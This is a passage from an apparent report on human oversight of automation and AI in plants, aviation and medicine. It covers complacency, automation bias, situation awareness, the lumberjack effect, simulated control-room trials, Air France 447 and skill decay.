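Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency in 2000, writing that "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). They argued that operators are complacent only if they check less often than the best possible rate. Someone who checks at that rate will still miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference, adds that the best rate is very difficult to define.

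The same objection appears in *Complacency as a Causal Factor in Accidents*, a paper by Innes-Jones for a chemical engineers' symposium. Innes-Jones argues that operators may decide to check a reliable system less often after weighing the lighter workload against the chance of a failure. Investigators who call this complacency may blame the operator without looking for other causes.

Bagheri and Jamieson tried to calculate the best monitoring rate for a flight simulation with several tasks. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model of how efficiently people divide their attention. In the model, the best monitoring pattern is the same however reliable the automation is. When the model was fitted to earlier data, it showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, which supports the claim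 that they were complacent. But their efficiency improved over time, whereas complacency should have reduced it.

The definition of complacency used here already addresses Moray and Inagaki's objection, because it refers to what the risk warrants. Their point about blame also holds, but it doesn't make the operator a reliable backup, because even someone who checks at the best possible rate can miss a failure.

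What the risk warrants can be worked out, at least roughly. Checking pays when

(chance of error) × (chance the check finds it) × (cost of the error) > cost of checking.

Suppose an AI proposes turbine maintenance jobs to drop, and an engineer can check each proposal in half an hour, at a cost of £50. One proposal in 100 is wrong, a check finds 80 per cent of the wrong ones, and a wrongly dropped job costs the company £20,000. Each check is then worth 0.01 × 0.8 × £20,000 = £160, so the engineer should check every proposal. If the supplier improves the AI so that only one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, a check is worth £16, which is less than it costs.

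The answer also depends on whose losses go into the sum. Suppose the engineer personally suffers £2,000 worth of trouble from a missed error, while the losses to everyone, including the plant's neighbours, come to £200,000:

| Whose losses count | Cost of an error | Value of a check, 1 error in 100 | Value of a check, 1 error in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's | £2,000 | £16 | £1.60 |
| The company's | £20,000 | £160 | £16 |
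| Everyone's | £200,000 | £1,600 | £160 |

With the better AI, the £50 check is worthwhile only if the neighbours' losses are counted. With the worse AI, it is worthwhile for the company but not for an engineer with other work waiting. An engineer who skips the check in that case is responding sensibly to how the company has arranged the job, and a lecture on complacency would not change the engineer's incentives.

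A plant can skip checks on a new AI's proposals without becoming less safe than it was with the old one. When every proposal from the old AI was checked, two wrong proposals in 1,000 got through, compared with one in 1,000 from the new AI without checks. Checking every proposal from the new AI would cut this to 0.2 in 1,000, at a cost of £62,500 for each error caught. That is more than catching an error is worth to the company, but much less than it is worth to society as a whole.

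A serious weakness of this calculation is that it needs the AI's error rate, which the three nuclear regulators knew of no way to quantify in 2024. The rate can also change after the plant is modified, and a company that has stopped checking will discover the change only through the resulting losses. Checking one proposal in ten would give some warning. If the error rate rose back to one in 100, these checks would find about eight errors for every 10,000 proposals the AI made, instead of about one.

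The chance that a check finds the error matters just as much. If it fell from 80 to 20 per cent, a check on the old AI would be worth only £40 to the company, less than the check costs. The 1993 experiment gives a reason to expect some fall, since people with steady automation became worse at catching its failures. In that case, ordering people to check more often is a poor use of their time unless they also get better at finding errors.

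### Wrong advice in recent trials

Most recent trials come from medicine, where researchers can plant wrong advice and compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, takes its clearest estimate from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy among inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Among very experienced radiologists it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, so experience gave some protection, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

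Trials in which people commit to an answer before they see the advice give much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 cases, about 7 per cent, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the proportion was above 25 per cent. In 29 cases, correct advice led them to correct a wrong judgement. Time pressure did not make experts defer to wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

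*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar design with the American public and with cadets at the West Point military academy. Members of the public switched to wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to wrong advice. The experiment covered only errors of commission, so it does not show what either group would have missed if the AI had given no advice.

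The gap between the 7 per cent and the sharp drop in the radiologists' performance is not a measure of how much answering first helps, because the tasks differ and the figures were calculated differently. The 7 per cent is a share of all cases with AI support, including those where the advice was right, so the chance that wrong advice overturns a correct answer must be higher.

Some results are more encouraging. In a trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists judged that 6.5 per cent of an AI's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, statements with no basis in the patient's record. Cardiologists overseeing the AI identified most of these, and the combination made fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex, and the cardiologists had the records to compare them with.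 An engineer who reviews an AI's summary with the source documents open can check it in a similar way, unlike an operator who has to judge 13 valve movements at once.

The setting of a study also affects the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks like their own, and similar studies that did find it reported a much weaker bias. Many of the others paid online workers to judge matters they neither knew nor cared about. Plant operators resemble the experts more than the online workers, so the highest laboratory figures probably overstate how often operators would follow wrong advice.

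People who distrust a tool can still be misled by it. Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for a specialist to judge. It reduced errors for some readers on some cases and increased them for others, including readers who said they mistrusted it. The researchers suggest several mechanisms that do not depend on trust. A reader who is unsure about a faint mark may wait to see whether the software flags it, and dismiss the mark if it does not. A more sensitive tool usually gives more false prompts, and dealing with them leaves less time to look for what the tool has missed. Control-room crews have the same problem when alarms fill the screen.

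### Reviews that last for months

The nuclear industry uses AI mostly on documents, where nobody has to react in minutes. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, considers what happens when regulators' staff use AI to summarise safety submissions and check them against the rules. Such reviews take months or years and pass through several layers of people who must give written reasons, all of which should help to catch an AI's errors.

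Stein argues that slow work has its own dangers. Reviewers get used to an AI that is usually right and start to treat the absence of a warning as evidence that a submission has no problem. The documents are so long that reviewers are always tempted to accept a summary, and each may assume that another has checked it. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, a reviewer who checks everything finds nothing wrong 19 times out of 20, and may have stopped checking by the time a serious error appears.

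Stein acknowledges that no direct evidence supports this yet, because regulators have made little use of AI in reviews. The argument rests on experiments that lasted minutes or hours. It is still plausible, since attention in the 1993 experiment lapsed only after a period of steady automation, and months of steady use offer far more opportunity for this to happen.

In a small study of a different desk task, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look at borderline cases and the kinds of answer on which the AI was weak. The checking formula supports this preference, because a check is worth most where an error is most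 likely, but checking this way misses errors wherever the AI seems strong.

### Which remedies work

The simplest remedies have been the least effective. In a second flight experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error, which suggests that two human checks may be less independent than they appear. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify them.

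Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them helped. Students with this training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, so Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training is a little too sweeping. But students taught about the errors still followed over 40% of the wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as the other students. According to Stein, aviation training works better when pilots experience deliberate failures of the automation than when instructors only warn them that it can fail.

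Having the AI explain its advice is a popular remedy, but there is little evidence that it works. Stein cites a randomised study across 13 American states, in which clinicians diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points when explanations were added, and the 2.2-point difference could easily be chance. An AI can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, notes that explanations can even increase trust in wrong recommendations.

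Operators may benefit more from information about what the system is doing than from an argument for its advice. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) cites a nuclear power plant study in which operators supervised automation better when they could see which components were running, how they worked and how they interacted. This is one of the few results from a high-hazard plant, although it concerns conventional automation rather than AI.

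The evidence for showing uncertainty is weaker than its popularity suggests. A general warning is not enough, since the students in the flight task knew that the aid was fallible and followed it anyway. In the nuclear questionnaire, each choice came with the reliability of both sources, and the preference for the computer disappeared. That result supports showing the uncertainty of each recommendation next to the instrument readings. But the percentages in the questionnaire were correct by definition. If an AI's stated confidence is wrong, displaying it could lead people not to check outputs that they should.

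Making reviewers answer first gives them a view of their own to compare with the AI's. Stein recommends this for findings that matter to safety, but it does not remove the problem. Across several medical studies that Stein cites, clinicians abandoned a correct first answer for a wrong one in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. People could also evade the rule by giving a token first answer and holding back their real decision until they have seen the advice. Recording the first answer would make this harder, and would show the company how often the AI changes people's minds for the worse. The method takes nearly as much work as doing the task without AI, so companies will be able to use it only for the most important decisions, and it does not help when an AI moves valves continuously.

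Making checks easier may work better than urging people to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. In the checking formula, linking each AI statement to the paragraph it is based on lowers the cost of a check and raises the chance of finding an error. If the half-hour check on the maintenance software took five minutes, it would cost about £8 and would be worth that cost to the company even with the better AI.

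Planted test faults are errors that the company deliberately puts into the AI's output to see whether people catch them. They give engineers more reason to check. Suppose the company plants an error in one proposal in 20, a half-hour check has an 80% chance of finding it, and missing it causes the engineer the same £2,000 worth of trouble as missing a real one. The check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £2,000 = £80 to the engineer, which is more than the half hour costs. Planted faults also let the company measure the chance that a check finds an error, which it would otherwise have to guess.

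Stein recommends blind tests of this kind for nuclear reviews and suggests watching for a fall in the detection rate, but reports no trial. The evidence for the tests is indirect. In the 1993 study, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable at times, and pilots learn from failures staged by instructors. Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors, particularly if these are cruder than the AI's own. A company can plant a wrong citation in a draft review and remove it before anyone uses the document, but it cannot safely plant faults in an AI that controls a distillation column. Operators would have to face planted faults on a simulator, where they know that a fault is likely.

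## Situation awareness: knowing the state of the plant

An operator who notices that an AI has gone wrong still has to know what the plant is doing before they can put it right. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, gave the standard account of it in the late 1980s and divided it into three levels. Take the tank whose cooling pipe slowly blocks while an AI opens the cooling valve to compensate:

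- **Perception:** the operator sees that the valve is 90 per cent open and the temperature is normal.
- **Understanding:** the operator works out that the tank should not need so much cooling, so something must be obstructing the flow.
- **Projection:** the operator foresees that the valve will soon be fully open and that the temperature will then climb towards the safety limit.

Each level depends on the one before but does not follow from it. One operator may see the valve position and attribute it to a warm day. Another may suspect a blockage but assume there are hours left to deal with it. A person who takes over from an AI needs all three levels, because they have to choose an action based on how it will affect the plant.

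Situation awareness is different from attention, which is what a person is looking at or thinking about. An operator can watch a tank's temperature all morning and learn nothing about its pipes. Awareness is also different from workload, which is how much a task demands of a person. A crew busy starting up a reactor may know the plant's state exactly, and a crew with little to do on a quiet night may have only a vague idea of it. A tool that reduces workload can therefore leave awareness unchanged or make it worse.

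### How researchers measure awareness

The best-known method of measuring situation awareness is to freeze a simulator without warning, blank the screens and ask operators questions such as "How far open is the cooling valve?" Researchers then compare the answers with the true values. But this partly tests memory, and an operator who knows where to find a reading doesn't need to remember it. The freezes also interrupt the work.

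Researchers can instead ask questions while the simulation runs and the screens stay visible. This is closer to real work, but a question about the valve may prompt the operator to look at it for the first time.

Self-ratings are the easiest to collect, but people cannot report that they have missed something if they do not know they have missed it. A common questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), also mixes awareness with other things. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, give its formula:

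awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how unstable, complex and changeable the situation feels, and supply is how much attention the person feels able to give it. Suppose two operators both rate their understanding of the plant at 15 and their supply at 14. If one rates the demand at 12 and the other at 18, their awareness scores are 17 and 11. The whole difference comes from demand, which is close to workload.

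Eye trackers record where people look and for how long. They can show that an operator never looked at the valve position, but not whether one who did look thought that 90 per cent was odd.

### Out of the loop

Someone who controls a process by hand reads the instruments, makes a change, sees its effect and adjusts. When a machine does this and the person only watches, the person is "out of the loop". Endsley and Kiris described in 1995 how this makes people slower to notice that something is wrong and less able to take over.

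Complacency is part of the reason, because people miss more when they check less. But even people who check often learn less by watching than by acting, as Bainbridge argued, and the automation changes the evidence they see. If a person worked the tank's cooling valve by hand, the temperature would rise whenever they failed to open it further, and they would soon suspect the pipe. Under automatic control, the AI opens the valve further and the temperature stays normal, so the operator doesn't see that warning.

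Operators also have to keep track of what the automation is controlling, which readings it relies on and when it will disengage. The Yokkaichi operators who telephoned a colleague could see the valves moving, but could not tell whether the AI had found a better way to run the column or had gone wrong.

Research on driving suggests that automation's effect on situation awareness depends largely on what people do with the time it frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers who turned to other tasks while using automation had worse awareness than in manual driving. A control-room operator with an AI running one unit will usually have other units to look after, and the company may have installed the AI so that the operator could do this.

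### The four stages a machine can take over

How far out of the loop a person is depends on which parts of the work the machine does. Researchers commonly distinguish four stages:

| Stage | What the machine does | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Selects and highlights readings | Flags that the cooling valve is unusually far open |
| Analysing it | Combines readings into a diagnosis | Reports that the cooling pipe is probably blocking |
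| Deciding | Recommends or chooses an action | Recommends emergency cooling |
| Acting | Carries the action out | Opens the emergency valve |

The machine can do more or less within each stage. At the decision stage, for example, it may list several options, recommend one, or carry one out unless the operator objects.

One system has a higher degree of automation than another if it takes over later stages as well, or does more within the same stage. This definition ranks systems but doesn't measure how much automation each has, so nobody can say whether a machine that does all of the diagnosis is more automated than one that does a little diagnosis and a little deciding.

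### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how performance changed with rank. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if an outcome rises with every step up in automation and −1 if it falls with every step.

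People with more automation did better on the main task while the automation worked (average tau of 0.51), but worse when it failed and they had to do the task themselves (−0.34). Their situation awareness was also lower (−0.29). This pattern is known as the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions, which on the tank is the step from "the pipe is probably blocking" to "start emergency cooling".

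If this is right, no degree of automation is best for both routine operation and failures. But the meta-analysis has less evidence for the harms of automation than for its benefits. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance on the main task after a failure, while 16 measured it in routine conditions. The results for failures and for awareness were statistically significant in one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Neither would have been significant in the more usual two-sided test. The meta-analysis also counted errors of omission and commission as signs of lost awareness, so part of the loss it found may be automation bias.

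The main challenge comes from Jamieson and Skraaning, who worked with control-room simulator studies at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway and wrote *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment* (2018). They hold that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and they doubt that anyone can use experimental data to predict how people will perform in complex systems.

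In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators on a full-scale nuclear simulator. Crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with a computerised procedure system set to one of three degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close during the work, crews with more automation did not respond significantly worse, and they had better situation awareness by the researchers' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

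### The reply, and what would settle the matter

The most important objection from Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in their reply *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, is that the automation in this study never failed. The fault was in a plant valve, and the procedure system kept working and could help the crew deal with it. The study suggests that crews with more automation can still handle a fault in the plant, but a backup to AI has to handle faults in the AI.

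They also objected that the measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings mattered most, but not whether they knew the values of those readings. The accident at Three Mile Island shows why this matters. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the panel showed only that the control system had signalled it to close. An operator could have known that the valve's position was crucial and still believed it was shut.

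The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance when something goes wrong. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, with more out-of-the-loop problems reported at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight, but Wickens and colleagues thought they deserved more. Self-ratings are weak evidence, but their conflict with the main measure is a reason to want a better measure.

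Finally, the study had only eight crews in each condition. If more automation worsens the handling of failures by half a standard deviation, usually called a medium effect, an experiment that tests the same eight crews under two conditions has only about a one in four chance of detecting it. A four in five chance would require about 34 crews, more than most nuclear stations have. Finding no significant difference with eight crews is therefore weak evidence that no difference exists.

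Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. Their evidence covers automation failures, but few of the participants were professionals. Their critics, Jamieson and Skraaning, studied professionals but did not include an automation failure. The debate has since shifted to what counts as an automation failure.

An experiment could settle much of this. Licensed crews would work on a full-scale simulator with a procedure system that had been right for a long time and then gave a wrong step or failed to mention a stuck valve. The degree of automation would vary between crews, and the researchers would measure routine performance and the crews' knowledge of current readings. If the lumberjack effect holds in control rooms, the crews whose system chose the actions would do best before the error and worst after it. If Jamieson and Skraaning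 are right, crews would cope with the error about equally well at every degree of automation. Until someone runs this experiment, an operating company would be wise to assume that the effect is real, because training crews for a problem that turns out to be small does much less harm than leaving them unprepared for a large one.

### Experiments in a simulated chemical control room

Researchers in Turin and Dublin have tested AI advice more directly. They recruited 92 volunteers with an average age of 25, most of them master's students in chemical engineering, along with some doctoral candidates and professors. After 30 to 45 minutes of training, each person ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The plant had 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. Amazu and colleagues divided the volunteers into four groups of 23, each with a different kind of support:

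- paper procedures, with every alarm shown in white;
- paper procedures, with alarms coloured by priority;
- procedures on a screen, with coloured alarms;
- procedures on a screen and coloured alarms, plus recommendations from an AI.

The AI combined a probabilistic model of the process, built largely from its physical equations, with reinforcement learning. It forecast up to ten minutes ahead, could report a fault before any alarm sounded, and gave a shortened procedure with exact settings. As a safeguard, it used a setting from the reinforcement learning component only if that setting fell within the range the probabilistic model recommended.

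Every participant faced the same three scenarios in the same order, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes. In the easiest, the automatic control of nitrogen flow into the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the flow by hand to maintain the pressure. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a backup that took two minutes to start and slow a pump in the meantime. In the hardest, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms. Nobody could repair it from the control room, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator dealt with the fault.

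Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, compared each group with the next, using data from 87 people. These are the main differences that reached statistical significance:

| Change in support | Pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Cooling fault with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms coloured by priority | Fewer alarms | None | Fewer errors, but less accurate settings |
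| Procedures on screen instead of paper | Faster response | Fewer poor performances, but also fewer of the best | Fewer alarms acknowledged |
| AI recommendations added | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms | Faster and more accurate, fewer alarms, better outcomes | More alarms acknowledged |

Moving procedures from paper to a screen made little difference. Of 31 comparisons between the paper and screen groups, three showed significant differences, when one or two would be likely by chance alone. The AI helped a good deal in the two easier scenarios, mostly by making people faster. It did not significantly reduce the failure rate in any of the three scenarios.

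The AI made almost no measurable difference during the alarm flood, when operators most need help, and colouring the alarms seems to have helped more. The AI may have helped so little because the researchers could not model the whole process and instead gave it a smaller model made for this scenario. The result gives reason to doubt that AI advice will help an overloaded crew.

The evidence on workload is mixed. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), the 25 people who had the AI felt less frustrated than the 23 who did not, but their overall workload scores were not significantly different. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) found that people with the AI had smaller pupils, a sign of less mental effort, but their pulse, skin temperature and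 sweating did not differ significantly from those of people without it.

### Did the AI reduce awareness?

In their 2024 comparison, Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured situation awareness with SART, a self-rating questionnaire, and by asking each participant three questions during a scenario, one for each of Endsley's levels. They scored the answers from 1 to 5. The group with the AI scored significantly lower on perception, on projection and overall than the group without it. The self-ratings did not differ significantly, so the participants with the AI apparently knew less about the plant without realising it.

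The papers on these experiments disagree about how AI support affects situation awareness. In the abstract of *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) report increased awareness, but in their results the group with the AI scored lower on both measures, and they warn of over-reliance. They also report 47 participants in total but give group sizes of 23 and 25, which add up to 48. The results deserve more weight than the abstract, and they agree with those of Mietkiewicz and colleagues.

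A bigger problem is that Amazu and colleagues asked the two groups different questions, so a lower score in one group does not show lower awareness. To test perception, they asked people without the AI which of two alarms to verify first, and why. They asked people with the AI what the decision support system was about.

The projection question avoids this problem. The researchers asked everyone what their actions would change in the system and why, and people with the AI still gave worse answers. This is the best evidence from these experiments that the AI reduced awareness. It fits with Abbas and colleagues' eye-tracking maps, in which people with the AI looked more at its suggestions and less at the procedures. They could carry out the right steps without working out what those steps would do. But the researchers who scored the answers could presumably tell who had the AI, which may have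 influenced their scoring.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest using the AI when time is short and working through the ordinary procedures when it is not. This would give operators some practice in understanding the plant. But the AI gave no clear benefit in the most pressing scenario, and operators may not know how much time they have during an upset.

The results apply only partly to plants. Students with less than an hour's training know little about the plant, so they may rely on an AI more than operators would. Abbas and colleagues noticed that participants with more industry experience tended to prefer the on-screen procedures, although they based this on a handful of people. But operators would use such a tool for years, so over-reliance would have far longer to develop.

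The experiments also share the main gap in the Halden study, because the researchers treated the AI's advice as correct throughout. The results show that people with good advice act faster and may understand less. No participant had to recover the plant after bad advice, so the results do not show how much any loss of understanding would matter.

The AI gave brief instructions and a number that an operator could compare with a gauge. It was not a language model. An assistant that explains faults in ordinary language, as the Argonne engineers intend PRO-AID to do, might improve understanding by giving reasons. But it would also give a busy operator more to read, and a fluent explanation of the wrong fault could leave them with a clear but false picture of the plant.

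### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012. Investigators and commentators have blamed the crew's awareness, their flying skills and the cockpit's design. The case is a good test of how far each of these can explain a failed takeover.

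Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured the aircraft's airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended, and left two co-pilots to fly by hand at 35,000 feet while the captain was resting. One of them pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. The airspeed readings were wrong for only about the first minute, but the crew mostly kept the nose up when they needed to lower it to recover. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

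The crew clearly lacked situation awareness. One co-pilot noticed within seconds that they had lost the speed readings, so perception did not fail entirely, but nobody aboard ever recognised the stall. Investigators who stop at "loss of situation awareness" have only restated that the crew did not know what was happening, without explaining why.

A gap in the co-pilots' skills explains how the emergency began. A pilot who loses the airspeed readings in level flight can hold a known nose angle and engine power until the readings return, without working out the cause. The co-pilots had not been trained to do this, or to fly by hand, at high altitude. Other crews lost their readings in similar aircraft and kept control, which suggests that the cockpit design alone did not make the crash inevitable.

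The design does help explain why the crew never recovered. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, until the measured airspeed became so low that the computer rejected the data as invalid and silenced the warning. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the data became valid again and the warning came back. The warning could therefore mislead him about which action was correct. No instrument directly showed the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, which would have revealed the stall. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. He had not made the mistakes that led to the stall, but he did not recognise it either.

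The most plausible explanation is that the crew stalled the aircraft through lack of skill, and poor displays helped to keep it stalled. Better training might have prevented the stall. Once it had begun, clearer displays would probably have been the crew's best chance of understanding it in time.

Most differences between a plant and an aircraft help the operator. A plant usually has a safe state, automatic protection covers the fastest faults, and crews can often take half an hour over a diagnosis. But an AI controller may also hand over control because its sensors disagree, and the operator would then have to rely on the same unreliable readings. On a unit with hundreds of sensors, like the one at Kawasaki, finding the faulty ones could take much of that time.

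Confusing displays are also common in nuclear stations. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, studied 59 reported events at Chinese nuclear plants between 2021 and 2025. They found interface problems in 42.6 per cent of the events, and the odds that staff had departed from a procedure were 2.35 times as high in those events as in the others. They point to mismatches between a procedure's wording and what the screen showed as a main cause. The odds figure is uncertain because the sample is small, and the sample leaves out the many occasions when operators coped with a poor display and nobody filed a report.

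The Air France case suggests some requirements for the display of an AI that controls part of a plant. When the AI hands over control, the display should show which readings the AI has rejected as unreliable and what it was doing just before. An alarm should stay on until the danger has passed, even if the data behind it become invalid. Designers should test whether people who walk in halfway through an emergency, as the captain did, can work out from the display what is happening.

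## Loss of skill: what fades and what is never learned

A crew that has noticed an AI's failure and worked out what the plant is doing still has to put things right. Giving a task to AI can weaken that ability in three ways:

- **Skill decay** is the fading of a skill a person once had, through lack of use. An operator who set the Yokkaichi valves by hand for ten years and then left them to the AI for three may overshoot on taking them back.
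- **Deskilling** is the loss of skill in a workforce because the work no longer calls for it. Nobody has to forget anything for this to happen. The operators who knew the valves retire, and the company has no reason to train others to replace them.
- **Missed learning** is a newcomer's failure to acquire a skill because AI did the task from the start.

Practice will usually restore a decayed skill, but someone who never learned to set the valves has to start from the beginning. After deskilling, the company may have nobody left to teach them.

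People may also do worse without a tool because the work now feels like too much trouble. This temporary drop in effort is easy to mistake for a loss of skill. Researchers can tell the two apart by testing people again some days later, or with something at stake, but experiments on AI and skill have often done neither.

### Hand skills, diagnosis and knowledge of the plant

An operator who takes over from an AI needs hand skills, such as opening a valve by the right amount at the right moment, diagnostic skill to trace a screenful of alarms to a stopped pump, and knowledge of the plant, such as which tanks the pump feeds. Psychologists study how such abilities fade by training people, testing them, and testing them again after a period without practice.

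*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined the results of 53 articles, most of which used this method. It measured the loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores spread. Performance fell by an average of 0.75 on physical tasks and 1.15 on cognitive tasks, which involve problem solving and decisions. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.15 leaves an average trainee at a level that only one in eight trainees scored below at the end of training. For a loss of 0.75, the figure is nearly one in four.

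Accuracy faded about three times as much as speed, so an operator who is out of practice may act promptly but choose the wrong setting. Problem solving and continuous control also faded more than fixed sequences such as preflight checks, although the researchers had expected the reverse. Crews may therefore remain able to follow a written procedure for longer than they can work out a fault that no procedure covers.

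These figures show which skills fade more reliably than they show how soon. Laboratory studies supplied 88 per cent of the data. Half of the results came from gaps of one to seven days, and only three from gaps of more than a year. Arthur and colleagues even found a smaller average loss after one to three months than after a few days, presumably because different studies used different tasks. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of research closer to real workplaces, found an average loss of only 0.38 and no clear linear relationship with the length of the gap.

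Later work has more data on long gaps. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on 457 reports and estimates that people who stop using a skill lose half their training gains in accuracy in about six and a half months, and half their gains in speed in 13 months. But it covers only skills that involve movement, so its estimates are more relevant to working a valve than to diagnosing a fault. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), an earlier dissertation on the same body of research, leaves out written and spoken tests because a person may be able to recite the steps of a task and still be unable to carry them out. An operating company that checks its operators' manual skills with a written exam could therefore overestimate those skills.

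None of this evidence shows how quickly knowledge of the plant fades. That knowledge can also become outdated without fading, as when an operator remembers perfectly how the pipes ran before the last modification but doesn't know how they run now.

### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

Most people in retention studies have only just learned the task, whereas many operators have years of practice. Airline pilots are a closer match to these operators. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, removing different parts of their usual automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. All had trained thoroughly in flying by hand, but only two said they ever practised with the autopilot and its steering cues both off.

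The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. On the way into the airport, they strayed too far from the assigned speed in 8 per cent of cases with the autopilot and 15 per cent when flying fully by hand, a difference that could be due to chance. Pilots sometimes did worse when they shared control with the automation than when they flew without it. When they had to break off a landing and climb away, they strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases if they steered while the automation set the engine power, but in 2 of 32 if they did both themselves.

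The thinking skills needed for hand-flying had declined much more. The researchers asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons, as pilots did before flight computers, and none of the 16 had kept practising this. Fifteen could still tune the equipment, but only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. The pilots did not keep track of where the aircraft was and what came next.

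Casner and colleagues also switched off the automatic warnings and made three instruments fail in turn. The pilots nearly always remarked that something was wrong. When an altimeter failed, however, five of the 16 pilots did not check the other altimeters, and 12 left their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, much as on Air France 447, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times. The pilots met the first condition for a backup, noticing the failure, far more reliably than the later conditions.

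Nobody had tested these pilots before they came to rely on automation, so the study cannot show how much skill they had lost. Some may never have been good at sorting out conflicting instruments, since three of them recalled little early training in it. But the pattern matches the meta-analysis and a 1971 experiment that Casner's team describe. In that experiment, pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their control skills, while their memory for procedures and their judgement of abnormal situations got much worse.

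Hand-flying skills can also fade. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) compared 57 Airbus pilots with very different amounts of practice and training, and found that both significantly affected how well the pilots flew without aids.

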